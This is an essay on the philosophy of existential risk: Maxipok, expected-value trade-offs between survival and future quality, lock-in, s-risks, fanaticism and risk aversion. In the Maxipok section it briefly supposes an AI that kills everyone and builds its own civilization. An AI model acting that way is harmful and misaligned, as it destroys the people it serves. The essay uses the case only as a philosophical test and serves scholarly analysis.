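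The first part is what the change in the chance of survival would be worth if the future stayed as good as before. The second is the change in how good the future is, multiplied by the chance that humanity survives.

In the paper's main example, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% worse at all later times. If the future is worth 100 points when humanity survives without such a government, removing the extinction risk adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 point of expected value, and the lower quality subtracts 1 × 5 = 5 points. Expected value would therefore fall from 99 to 95.

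The largest loss of quality worth accepting is 1 − P₀/P₁, which is 1% here. Other dangers do not change this limit if they lower both survival probabilities in the same proportion. But the example counts only one century of terrorism. If the 1% risk recurred every century and most of the future's value came after the danger had passed, the government would be worth forming provided the danger would otherwise last more than about five centuries.

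The second part of the sum can be negative even if the policy makes nobody's life worse. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, repeats Trammell's point that a world that needs saving from extinction is more likely to be badly coordinated or badly run, so its future is probably worth less than average. Suppose our world is equally likely to be orderly, with no extinction risk and a future worth 100, or disorderly, with a 20% risk and a future worth 40. P is then 90% and K is about 73. A policy that removed the 20% risk would raise P by ten points but lower K to 70, because every world it saves is a disorderly one. The gain would be 4, rather than the 7.3 it would be if K stayed the same. If the policy also added an extinction risk in both kinds of world, it would break even at an added risk of 5.7%. Someone who looked only at the chance of survival would accept up to 10%.

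### Bostrom's Maxipok rule

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok for people who want to do what is best for humanity as a whole. Under the rule, they should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", which means any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Only P matters, and a future 5% below its potential still counts as OK, so the world government is the better choice under Maxipok even though it lowers expected value.

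Ignoring K would do no harm if policies could hardly change it. This would be true under an assumption Forethought calls Dichotomy, which holds that possible futures fall into two clusters, one nearly worthless and one nearly as good as possible, and that nothing we do can produce a future between them. Bostrom has said that the more sharply the likely futures divide in this way, the more useful the idea of existential risk is. He has also suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best path over time.

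For Maxipok to be reliable when P changes by one percentage point, surviving futures have to be within about 1% of each other in value. Even if every surviving future were in the good cluster and worth between 98 and 100, a policy could still change K by two points, which is twice what the world government gains from survival.

Nor is it enough to think Dichotomy probably true. Suppose the world government would do no lasting harm if Dichotomy is true, because society would recover its freedom and diversity, but would cost 5% of the future if it is false. Someone who gives Dichotomy a probability of 70% should expect a loss of 1.5%, which is more than the gain in survival. Only people more than 80% confident in it should support the government. (This treats a good future as equally valuable in both cases. If the best futures would be much better under Dichotomy, less confidence would be enough.)

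### Would surviving futures all be about equally good?

One defence of Dichotomy is that good societies converge, so a society that achieved even 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90% of it. Forethought compares this to gravity, which pulls in any object that comes close enough to a planet. Societies might converge because people would eventually work out what is good and act on it. Great wealth might help, because once people had everything they wanted for themselves, even a weak wish to do good would direct most of what was left.

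An immortal dictator, however, might learn what is good and not care, or refuse to hear any argument that could change his mind. Selfish wants may also have no limit. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. And people who spend their wealth on moral causes may choose the wrong ones, such as covering planets with temples to a god who does not exist. MacAskill's own estimates of how well the future will go vary, but both are too low for survival to nearly guarantee the best future. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, he once expected a surviving humanity to achieve less than 1% of the value it could. In *Better Futures*, he treats a figure of just under 10% as close to his view.

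The second defence is that value has a ceiling low enough that most surviving futures would come near it. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that does not harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. Most people would say this future has at least a large share of the value any future could have.

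But few surviving futures may be like that. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* suggests treating the value of the future as the product of many factors, so that a society can do well on average and still fall far short. With ten factors at 80% each, the product is 11%. A rich and peaceful civilization might lose most of its value just by mistreating artificial minds. The essay surveys moral views, including some that put a ceiling on value, and finds that most plausible ones are "fussy" about which futures come close to the best. The ceiling also has to lie in a narrow range. If it is so low that today's world is already near it, a long future can add little.

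A third defence assumes the opposite, that the best use of resources is so much better than all others that only futures devoted to it matter. If pleasure is what counts, the best use might be to run whatever computer produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. Some evidence suggests that experiences vary this much. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and in one survey over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. Forethought takes no position on which view is right.

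Different groups may control different parts of space, so the future could have an intermediate value even if the best use of resources is thousands of times better than the rest. If the groups that choose the best use control 30% of space, the future is worth about 30% of the maximum, which Dichotomy rules out. People alive today might influence that share. A defender of Maxipok could reply that if power were spread over a vast number of groups, their differences would average out and nobody could change the total much, so survival would again matter most. That is possible, but it depends on no group gaining a large share of power.

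None of the three defences comes close to showing that surviving futures are within 1% of each other. Maxipok may still be useful when nobody can tell how a policy would affect K. Rival governments can also agree more easily on avoiding extinction than on what makes a good society. But maxipok is a poor guide when a policy has a large and foreseeable effect on K, as the world government does.

### Accepting extinction risk for a better future

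If a worse future can outweigh a better chance of survival, a better future can also make up for some extra risk. Suppose that a policy would give humanity, if it survives, a probability p of a future M times as good as the one we would otherwise expect. K then rises by a factor of 1 + p(M − 1). If the survival probability is P without the policy, the break-even added risk is

b = P × p(M − 1) / (1 + p(M − 1)).

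Suppose the survival probability is 90% and the chance of the better future is 1%. If that future would be ten times as good, K rises by 9%. The policy could then add about 7.4 percentage points of extinction risk, lowering the survival probability to 82.6%, before it did more harm than good. If the better future would be only 1.2 times as good, K rises by 0.2% and the policy could add less than 0.2 points. The table shows the break-even added risk, in percentage points, for other combinations.

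| Chance of the better future | 1.2 times as good | Twice as good | 10 times as good | 100 times as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 7.4 | 45 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 8.2 | 43 | 82 |
| 50% | 8.2 | 30 | 74 | 88 |

(A one-in-a-billion chance of a future 90 million times as good would also justify 7.4 points, which many people take as a reason to distrust such sums when p is tiny.)

A ceiling on value limits M. If the future we expect has a share s of the maximum possible value, no future can be more than 1/s times as good. M can therefore be as high as 10 for someone who puts s at 10%, which is roughly MacAskill's view, but no higher than 1.2 for someone who puts it at 83%. Even if the policy were certain to produce the best possible future, the first person should accept at most 81 percentage points of added extinction risk and the second at most 15. Jones's model has this kind of ceiling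 when γ is 2.

MacAskill uses similar figures to argue that people who care about the long-term future should work on improving it as well as on preventing extinction. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and its future if it survives would be worth 10% of the best we could achieve. Removing all the risk would gain 2% of the value of that best future (20% × 10%). Leaving the risk unchanged but making the future after survival as good as possible would gain 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much. Raising the value of that future from 10% to 12.5% of the best would gain as much as eliminating the risk.

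By the same arithmetic, a policy that raised K to 12.5% would break even if it cut the chance of survival from 80% to 64%. MacAskill does not recommend such a policy. His 36 to 1 ratio compares the sizes of two problems, and he thinks the strongest argument against his view is that improving the future may be much harder than preventing a catastrophe. Before accepting another 16 percentage points of extinction risk, a government should want better evidence that K will rise than anyone now has.

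We can test how good the best future could be by comparing it with a common-sense utopia. Forethought asks whether any future could be so good that we should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of it and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction soon. MacAskill and his co-author have the intuition that none could. But refusing this gamble shows only that the best future is less than 1,000 times as good as the utopia. If it were 900 times as good, even a 1% chance of it could offset about 81 percentage points of extinction risk.

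It is more useful to ask what risk of extinction would make the gamble fair. If someone would accept a risk of up to r to exchange common-sense utopia for the best possible future, they must think the best future is 1/(1 − r) times as good as the utopia. A limit of 17% implies it is 1.2 times as good, 50% implies twice as good, and 90% implies ten times as good. To get M, we also have to compare the utopia with the future we expect. If the best future is 1.2 times as good as the utopia, but we expect a future only half as good as the utopia, M is 2.4.

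In informal polls by Forethought, people were generally unwilling to take a 50% chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. That suggests a low limit on how good a life can be, though they may just not want to die, or may dislike gambling for such stakes. They may also be unable to imagine how good life could be. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few minutes, but it can't gain nearly as much in that time. Natural selection would therefore have favored a capacity for terrible pain more than one for overwhelming joy, and minds designed differently might be capable of both.

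A ceiling might also matter less than it seems to. If it applies to the total value of the universe, and the universe contains many other civilizations, humanity can change that total only slightly. Each improvement to our own future would then add about as much value as the last, as if there were no ceiling. The ceiling weakens the case for gambling with human survival only if it applies to humanity's own future, or if there is little of value elsewhere.

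### When a bad regime is as permanent as extinction

The world government in the example does so much harm because nobody can ever undo it. This is lock-in, the fixing of institutions, values or power so firmly that later generations cannot change them. There is little historical evidence of it so far. Rulers die, their heirs disagree with them, and foreign armies or new inventions overturn what they leave in place. A sceptic might say that the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade, so the harm from a policy that raised P but lowered K would last only a few centuries.

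Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that technology could remove each of these causes of change. A dominant government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, keep copies of the AI in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that the working version still had the same goals. Rulers might stop ageing or copy their minds into computers. They could design new citizens, most of them artificial, to approve of the regime, which would make spying on them unnecessary. If stars prove much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first might keep them for good.

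A regime would not need all this technology from the start. Leaders who expect to hold power for ten years might use that time to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. Suppose they have a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, and that risk halves in each later period. They then have about an 81% chance of never losing it. As with humanity's survival, the regime can last forever if its hazard rate falls fast enough. Setting up an emergency government could therefore be irreversible, even if everyone regards it as temporary.

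*Beyond Existential Risk* judges lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction, an opinion that depends heavily on how soon AI can do everything people can. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an essay on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, objects that a power ruling Earth would face competition from expanding alien civilizations in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not be permanent. This is a fair objection to the word "permanent", but it makes little difference to the calculation, because a regime that lasted a billion years would spoil the whole period for which Earth is likely to stay habitable.

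Extinction may not be perfectly permanent in this sense either. Forethought estimates a more than 50% chance that another species would rebuild civilization on Earth if most other mammals survived. If no species rebuilt it, Forethought puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of space at around 50%. If these newcomers would do as well as we would on average, extinction destroys only about a quarter of the value it seems to. In the world government example, extinction would then score 75 instead of zero, and forming no government would be worth 99.75. The largest loss of quality worth accepting to remove the 1% risk would fall from 1% to 0.25%. For people who expect the newcomers to do worse than us, the figure would be between the two.

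So the irreversibility of extinction does not by itself count in favour of the world government, because the government is irreversible too. A way to undo it would help. Suppose its founders intend to dissolve it once the world has good defences against bioweapons, and that it does no lasting harm if they succeed. It is then worth forming if its chance of becoming permanent is below 20%, since 20% of a 5% loss is 1%. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends clauses that would make major treaties lapse unless their members renew them. Such a clause helps only if the people in power would obey it, and a government strong enough to stop every terrorist may also be able to ignore it.

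### Is lock-in already an existential catastrophe?

Defenders of Maxipok can reply that an unending tyranny is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, so the chance of one already lowers P. If the world government had a 2% chance of becoming such a tyranny, it would add more existential risk than it removed, and creating it would fail Maxipok.

This answers critics who accuse Maxipok of preferring any form of survival to extinction. But the rule still fails in the original example, where the government is certain to reduce the future's value by 5%, which is far short of destroying most of it. A certain loss of 5% and a 5% chance of losing everything have the same expected loss, yet Maxipok gives no weight to the first and top priority to preventing the second.

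A definition of existential catastrophe also needs a dividing line. If it means losing more than half of the possible value, a regime that leaves 49% of that value is a catastrophe and one that leaves 51% is not. Someone following Maxipok would work hard to move from the first regime to the second but make no effort to improve on the second, although far more value lies above 51% than between 49% and 51%. The rule would work better if nearly every lock-in either did no harm or left almost nothing of value, but that would require Dichotomy to be true.

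The line also affects the result of the formula P × K, which scores every catastrophe at zero. Suppose a policy leads to a future worth 100 with 90% probability and to a locked-in regime worth 40 with 10% probability. The formula gives 90 if we count the regime as a catastrophe, and 94 if we count it as survival, since P is then 100% and K is 94. The second answer is right because it includes what the regime is actually worth. When a lock-in leaves something of value, it is safer to estimate that value directly than to argue about whether the lock-in counts as a catastrophe.

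People who think only extinction has lasting effects cannot rely on Maxipok either. On their view, the goal would be to keep some civilization descended from ours in existence, whatever it was like. As Forethought points out, an AI that killed everyone and built its own civilization would achieve that goal. Anyone who objects to such an AI is already judging the quality of the distant future.

### Futures worse than extinction

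Some futures might contain so much suffering that extinction would be better. Writers call this danger an s-risk. Knutsson quotes Tobias Baumann's definition, under which these futures contain severe suffering on a scale "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far." They might also contain many happy people. Possible causes include a war between great powers with far more advanced weapons, a sadistic ruler who controls many planets, and a society that creates vast numbers of minds without considering how they feel.

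Suppose there is a 10% risk of extinction and, if humanity survives, a 99% chance of a good future worth 100 and a 1% chance of a terrible one. A world government would cut the extinction risk to 5%, but by concentrating power, it would raise the chance of the terrible future, given survival, to 2%. The table compares the world government with doing nothing and with a vaccine stockpile that would cut the extinction risk by the same amount and change nothing else.

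| Score of the terrible future | K if people do nothing | Expected value of doing nothing | Of the vaccines | Of the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 98 | 88.2 | 93.1 | 91.2 |
| −400 | 95 | 85.5 | 90.3 | 85.5 |
| −1,000 | 89 | 80.1 | 84.6 | 74.1 |
| −15,000 | −51 | −45.9 | −48.5 | −191.9 |

The government stops being worthwhile once the terrible future is more than four times as bad as the good one is good. K is still 95 at that point, so people can reject a policy that makes humanity more likely to survive but slightly raises the chance of mass suffering without being pessimistic about the future as a whole. The vaccines are worthwhile until K reaches zero, when the terrible future is 99 times as bad as the good one is good. Beyond that, reducing extinction risk lowers expected value, and a policy that only increased the risk would seem to do good.

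Forethought argues that there is no limit to how bad a future can be, even if there is a limit to how good it can be. In its example, the solar system will become home to a huge number of beings in constant agony. A technology might bring civilization to a painless end first, but would otherwise make the agony ten times as widespread. If ten times the suffering is ten times as bad, we should use the technology only if it has more than a 90% chance of ending civilization. (The paper incorrectly states this condition as a chance below 10%.) Most people would want that chance to be high, which suggests that they think the more widespread agony would be much worse, whereas they don't think making a utopia ten times larger would make it that much better.

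If the value of the future has a ceiling but no floor, even a minuscule chance of a terrible future can make extinction better than survival. Humanity could in principle reach about 10²² star systems. If a common-sense utopia in one of them is already close to the ceiling, a hell that filled them all would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Any probability of that hell above one in 10²² would make K negative. Anyone who uses a ceiling to justify refusing gambles on a wonderful future therefore also needs a floor, or a reason to give minuscule probabilities less weight.

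MacAskill gives suffering some extra weight, but not nearly that much. In draft work that allows for uncertainty between moral views, he estimates that bad things should count about four to ten times as much as good things. If the terrible future is on the same scale as the good one, K stays positive unless the chance of the terrible future is at least 20% with a weight of four, or 9% with a weight of ten. He also expects people to create bad things less often than they miss opportunities to create good ones. But these weights already make the world government in the table neutral at best, and a terrible future could be much larger than a good one.

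Enormous numbers of beings could go on living lives worse than death if they had no way to end them. Farm animals and prisoners under torture have no such choice, and a designer could create artificial minds that were unable to switch themselves off.

### A limit on what we may do to prevent extinction

Knutsson argues, without relying on a calculation of K, that people should generally prevent extinction only by means that also reduce the risk of large-scale severe suffering, or at least do not increase it. He would treat the deaths in an extinction like those in any other mass killing, so ten billion deaths are worse than ten million because more people die. He doubts that the lost happiness of people who would never exist is bad at all, and would not call it a disaster.

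Knutsson's case depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. A driver may put pedestrians at slightly greater risk to get an injured person to hospital, but not merely to make someone's pleasure more intense. Creating happy people in the distant future is more like the second case, because nobody suffers if they never exist. If the future turns out terribly, its victims will not be the people who would have been happy if it had gone well, since such different histories would contain different people. The victims cannot have consented, and they never had a chance of benefiting. When living people prevent extinction partly to save themselves, he sees something selfish in exposing later beings to great harm.

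Applied to the table, his limit rules out the world government, however bad the terrible future would be. Strictly applied, it also rules out the vaccines. They leave the chance of a terrible future given survival at 1%, but they make survival more likely, so the overall chance of a terrible future rises from 0.9% to 0.95%. To stay within the limit, a vaccine programme would have to be combined with something that lowered the 1% by about a twentieth.

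That is a demanding condition. With 8 billion people alive, cutting extinction risk by five percentage points saves 400 million lives on average, and it would be hard to justify withholding that protection from them because of a further 0.05% chance of suffering in the distant future. Knutsson says "generally", which leaves room for exceptions, and he gives the deaths of living people great weight for their own sake. He also mentions, without relying on it, the idea that failing to create someone may not impose a risk on anyone. But letting a preventable plague kill existing people is a much more serious omission than not having a child.

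Extinction would not necessarily prevent the suffering, either. Wild animals would go on suffering if they survived us, and if another species or aliens took our place, they might create terrible futures too. If these replacements would be no kinder than us, Forethought's estimates of how likely they are imply that human extinction would prevent only about a quarter of the suffering it seems to. This lowers the stakes both for people who think K is negative and for people who think it is positive, but it doesn't change which of them should want humanity to survive. Anyone who hopes that humans will one day relieve suffering elsewhere has a further reason to keep them alive.

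MacAskill accepts that preventing mass suffering might be the top priority, depending on one's values and on how much anyone can do about it. He suspects that working for a better future is usually more valuable, partly because specialists have struggled to find ways to reduce the risk of mass suffering, but he says he is far from certain. That difficulty is a reason to spend effort elsewhere, but it doesn't justify a policy that makes mass suffering more likely.

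Many of the measures Knutsson favours would appeal to people who disagree with him about extinction. He recommends preventing great wars, improving political institutions, keeping malevolent people out of power, and building safeguards into AI that would prevent both extinction and mass suffering. These aims can conflict. A world government, for example, might prevent the wars that he considers the most prominent cause of s-risks, but it would also be the greatest possible prize for anyone seeking power. Forethought warns that people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadists or psychopaths.

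## Tiny probabilities, repeated gambles and aversion to risk

Maximizing expected value has its strangest implications when a policy is attractive only because of a minute chance of something enormous. A one-in-a-million chance of a future worth 200 million adds 200 to a policy's expected value. A policy offering that chance could therefore have a higher expected value than a certain future worth 100, even if it made extinction almost certain.

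Philosophers call the willingness to make such trades fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines it as the view that a chance of a large enough good is better than any guaranteed modest good, however small the probability. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) describes the view as also covering harms, so that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse. A fanatic should therefore choose certain extinction over a one-in-a-trillion chance of a sufficiently terrible future.

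### How reasonable trades lead to fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket offers 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night.

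The swaps could just as well be policies that each make the future ten times as good and cut the probability of survival by a thousandth of its current value. Hardly anyone would refuse the first, but after 700 of them humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of survival.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory falls into one of three groups. Reckless theories imply that the whole series of swaps is worth making, which amounts to fanaticism. Timid theories imply that one of the swaps is not worth making, no matter how much larger the new prize is. The remaining theories imply that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first. Someone who accepts this cannot rank the options from worst to best, and Beckstead and Thomas say little about this third position.

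### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson finds fanaticism counterintuitive too, but he doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities deserve much trust. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. His first argument uses a series of swaps like the devil's, but he concedes that people could refuse one of them. In his other arguments, he tries to show what refusing leads to.

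One argument starts from the principle that if one gamble is better than another, it should still be better when every prize in both is doubled. Anti-fanatics can keep this principle only if they hold that, at some tiny probability, no prize, however large, beats even the most trivial certain gain. But then there must be two probabilities between that one and certainty, as close together as we like, such that an astronomical prize at the lower probability is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one.

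Another argument starts from our uncertainty about how good or bad events in ancient Egypt were, since they count towards the total value of the world. Wilkinson proves that if this uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, a long shot can become better than a safe option that it did not beat before. Once the uncertainty is included, the long shot has at least as good a chance as the safe option of reaching any given level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some levels. Almost everyone agrees that such an option is better. Anti-fanatics therefore have to change their choice because of doubts about events that the choice cannot affect.

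His last argument supposes that the doubts are about the ancient Indus Valley and that years of research could settle them. Until they do the research, anti-fanatics must think the long shot better, even though they know they would stop thinking so whatever they discovered.

These are serious drawbacks, but the arguments do not force everyone to accept fanaticism. Wilkinson assumes that value adds up without limit, so that another happy life is always worth as much as the last. People who believe that total value has an upper limit deny this. He also admits that we may know enough about Egypt to rule out the kind of uncertainty that causes the problem.

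### What it costs to avoid fanaticism

An upper limit on value rules out the most extreme trades, but if the limit is high, a small chance of the best future can still offset a large extinction risk.

Beckstead and Thomas point out that a ceiling on value can also favor options that are very unlikely to help anyone. They imagine a utopia whose historians have good evidence that the past was wonderful too, but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide a horrible one. The utopians can either help everyone alive a little, or choose an option that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the past really was wonderful, total value is already near the ceiling, and helping everyone adds almost nothing. The second option may therefore rank higher, although it will almost certainly help nobody. A ceiling that covered only humanity's future would avoid this example, but parts of the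 future that a choice does not affect could cause a similar problem.

The other common proposal, which dates to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The simple version fails because any outcome can be divided into many less likely ones. An even chance of ten happy years, for example, covers countless slightly different lives, each very improbable. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider an improved version that ranks a policy's outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extreme ends, except to break ties.

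With a threshold of one in 100,000, this version still lets a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of a good enough future outweigh certain survival. A prize with a probability just below the threshold, however large, cannot outweigh a trivial prize with a probability just above it. Nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely enough to know which side of the threshold they fall on.

The rule is also dangerous when small risks add up. A thousand projects that each carry a one-in-200,000 chance of extinction carry a combined risk of about 0.5%, but a government that assessed them separately would ignore them all. Under the improved rule, however, a small change in a large risk still counts. If humanity has a 10% chance of extinction, lowering that by one part in a billion matters because extinction is not improbable enough to ignore.

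Accepting fanaticism also leads to problems. The St Petersburg gamble offers a half chance of winning 2, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite even though every prize is finite. A player who accepts that valuation would give up any winnings for another try. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every reckless theory either has a problem of this kind or violates an even more basic principle. They also show that reckless people should prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. Such people would care about a policy's effect on extinction only insofar as it changed the chance of an infinite good.

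A *Summary* of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes a middle position he calls permissivism, which leaves some of these options unranked. A government can check whether it needs to take sides by leaving out every outcome less likely than, say, one in a million and seeing whether the policy still looks worthwhile. The engineers' case, a 4% risk against a 10% danger, passes easily. A policy that fails this test is worthwhile only if fanaticism or something close to it is right.

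### Doubling the world or losing it

Repeating gambles with much larger probabilities can lead to the same result. Suppose a game has a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. One round raises expected value by 2%, since 0.51 × 2 = 1.02.

| Rounds played | Chance that anything survives | Value if it does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
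| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1 in 840 | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1 in 700,000 | about 1 million | 1.49 |

The economist Tyler Cowen put this game to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in an interview recorded in January 2022 (*Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, Conversations with Tyler). Bankman-Fried said he felt strongly that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. He asked for assurance that the second Earth would really add value, then accepted the game as a pure hypothetical. When Cowen objected that repeated play would leave nothing, he replied, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence." *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) reports that the judge sentencing him for fraud in March 2024 described him as willing to flip a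 coin over life on Earth.

The common long-run defence of expected value fails here because humanity has only one world, so one loss ends the series and wipes out all earlier gains. The defence, as Wilkinson explains it, is that if someone takes the same gamble many times and adds up the winnings, the average will almost certainly be close to the expected value. This defence would work for a million separate civilizations that each played 20 rounds. One or two would probably survive, each about a million times as good as before, and the average would come to 1.49 per civilization.

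The forum post *flipping out the cosmic coinflip thought experiment is bad* instead attributes the apparent paradox to our intuitions, and argues that there is none for anyone who fully accepts the premise. But people can understand a 699,999-in-700,000 chance of losing this world, even if few can picture one a million times as good.

Deciding in advance whether to play exactly 20 rounds means judging the whole series as a single policy. Playing still has the higher expected value, by 1.49 to 1. People who find this unacceptable therefore object to maximising expected value itself, at least when value has no ceiling, and considering the rounds together does not resolve their objection.

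If the game has no final round, judging the rounds one at a time by expected value leads to certain extinction, because playing one more round always has a higher expected value than stopping. A plan never to stop has an expected value of zero, so any plan to stop after a fixed number of rounds is better. No such plan is best, however, because stopping one round later would always be better.

A ceiling on value solves this second problem, but the advice is still not much more cautious. If the world could become at most ten times as valuable as it is now, maximizing expected value would mean playing exactly three rounds. That would leave a 13% chance of survival and raise expected value by only 6%.

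Governments are more likely to make the ordinary mistake of judging each policy separately. Suppose there are 150 possible policies, each of which would add two points to a future worth 100 but carry an independent 1% risk of extinction. Any one of them alone raises expected value from 100 to 0.99 × 102, or about 101. All 150 together would make the future worth 400 but cut the probability of survival to 22%, for an expected value of only 89. Enacting just 50 would give 121. After that, another policy would add a 1% risk of losing a future worth 200, and a gain of two points is not enough to justify it. Expected value gives the right answer if officials recalculate after each policy or choose the whole set at once.

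### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Many people would refuse even one round of the game. They may not think a doubled world is worth less than twice as much; they may simply dislike the risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory for such people, called risk-weighted expected utility. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, writes its formula as the value of the worst outcome plus a weighted sum of the possible improvements on it. For three outcomes worth u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, the score is

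u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of u₃) × (u₃ − u₂).

The function r turns probabilities into weights. If r(p) = p, the score is the ordinary expected value. Risk-averse people give improvements less weight than their probabilities, for example by using r(p) = p^1.5. A 51% chance then gets a weight of 0.36, so a round of the game scores 0.73 and they refuse to play.

This kind of risk aversion does not affect a choice between two extinction risks if the future would be equally good either way. With survival worth 100, the engineers' system scores 94 and leaving the danger alone scores 85, so the system is still the better choice. But risk aversion lowers the extinction risk people should accept for a better future. If the survival probability is 90% and a policy would certainly make the future 10% better, the policy is worth up to 8.2 percentage points of added extinction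 risk by expected value, but only 5.5 points with these weights.

Beckstead and Thomas point out that the theory does not prevent fanaticism, because a large enough prize can make up for any positive weight, however small. The theory raises the prize needed to justify a one-in-a-million chance from a million to a billion times the value of the safe option.

Risk-averse people's choices can also depend on whether they judge policies separately or together. With r(p) = p^1.4, an even chance of gaining 12 or losing 8 scores −0.42, so they would turn it down. Two such gambles, run independently, score +0.24 as a package. A committee would therefore reject both if it considered them separately but accept both if it considered them together. Wilkinson notes that it is unclear which way of judging is right.

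### Could risk aversion favour extinction?

*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022) applies the theory to people who want to do the most good for the far future. They can give money to a charity that lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, or to one that raises it by the same amount by working towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy life. The last column of the table gives the weight of each outcome when r(p) = p^1.5.

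| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and very happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, so the first charity does enormous good in expectation. With the risk-averse weights, the miserable future counts nearly five times as much as the happy one. A slightly higher chance of extinction makes both less likely, so the second charity becomes the better choice.

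Such a person need not be unusually cautious. Pettigrew imagines a birdwatcher who enjoys each new species equally. With these weights, she would take a guaranteed 35 new species over an even chance of 100 or none.

The argument assumes that morality requires us to choose by risk-weighted expected utility, using our own attitude to risk and an impartial measure of value. It also assumes that this measure treats a year of misery as about as bad as a year of happiness is good. A happy future might also contain great art and science, with no counterpart in a miserable future. Pettigrew finds that the result then holds only if the art and science make the happy future no more than about 2.5 times as valuable. This limit is higher for a more risk-averse person.

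He finds that the result doesn't depend on the overall probability of extinction or on how much the charities change it, but it depends heavily on how unlikely the two long futures are. With his figures, it holds only if the exponent in r is above about 1.4. If the happy future had a 10% chance and the miserable one 0.1%, still a ratio of 100 to 1, the exponent would have to exceed 3. The birdwatcher would then have to prefer 13 certain species to an even chance of 100, which is extremely cautious. So anyone who thinks a long and happy future is a realistic prospect can be moderately risk-averse and still want humanity to survive.

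Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, add that extinction is a poor way to prevent misery. Working directly against permanent tyranny, war and factory farming could make a miserable future less likely without giving up the chance of a happy one. They also doubt that extinction could be peaceful, because realistic ways of hastening it, such as building terrible weapons, would cause suffering now and might leave survivors in a worse world.

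One puzzle for the theory of risk aversion is that sufficiently risk-averse people may see harm in keeping an option open, which someone who maximizes expected value never would. In one example, two planets will share the same fate, with a 70% chance of utopia, worth 100 on each planet, and a 30% chance of dystopia, worth −100 on each. People who use r(p) = p² score this gamble at −2 on a single planet, so they would rather have no life there. If humanity ended itself now, the other planet would still face the gamble, and the total score would be −2. If humanity waited, it would have an even chance of becoming able to end life on both planets, which it would then do. Waiting scores −15.5, even though its only effect is to create a chance of preventing a gamble these people consider bad.

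### Whose attitude to risk should count?

Pettigrew has a second argument, meant for people who are not risk-averse. He imagines the leader of a group of eight roped climbers who must choose between a dangerous route to the summit and a safe descent, and cannot consult the others. Five of the eight would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are somewhat risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so even a bold philanthropist might have to act cautiously on their behalf.

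Kowalczyk and Venkatesh instead think the leader should turn back because she has no right to expose people to serious injury without their consent. That explanation also fits surgery. If a patient agrees to a risky but promising operation, the surgeon may go ahead without first finding out how cautious the patient is in general.

A deeper difficulty is that policies affect who will exist. In an example from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, a woman could have a child now who would grow up cautious and be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life. Or she could wait and have a different child, who would grow up bold and be certain to have a merely satisfying life. By the cautious child's attitude to risk she should wait, and by the bold child's she should not, so the principle implies that whichever child she has, she should have had the other.

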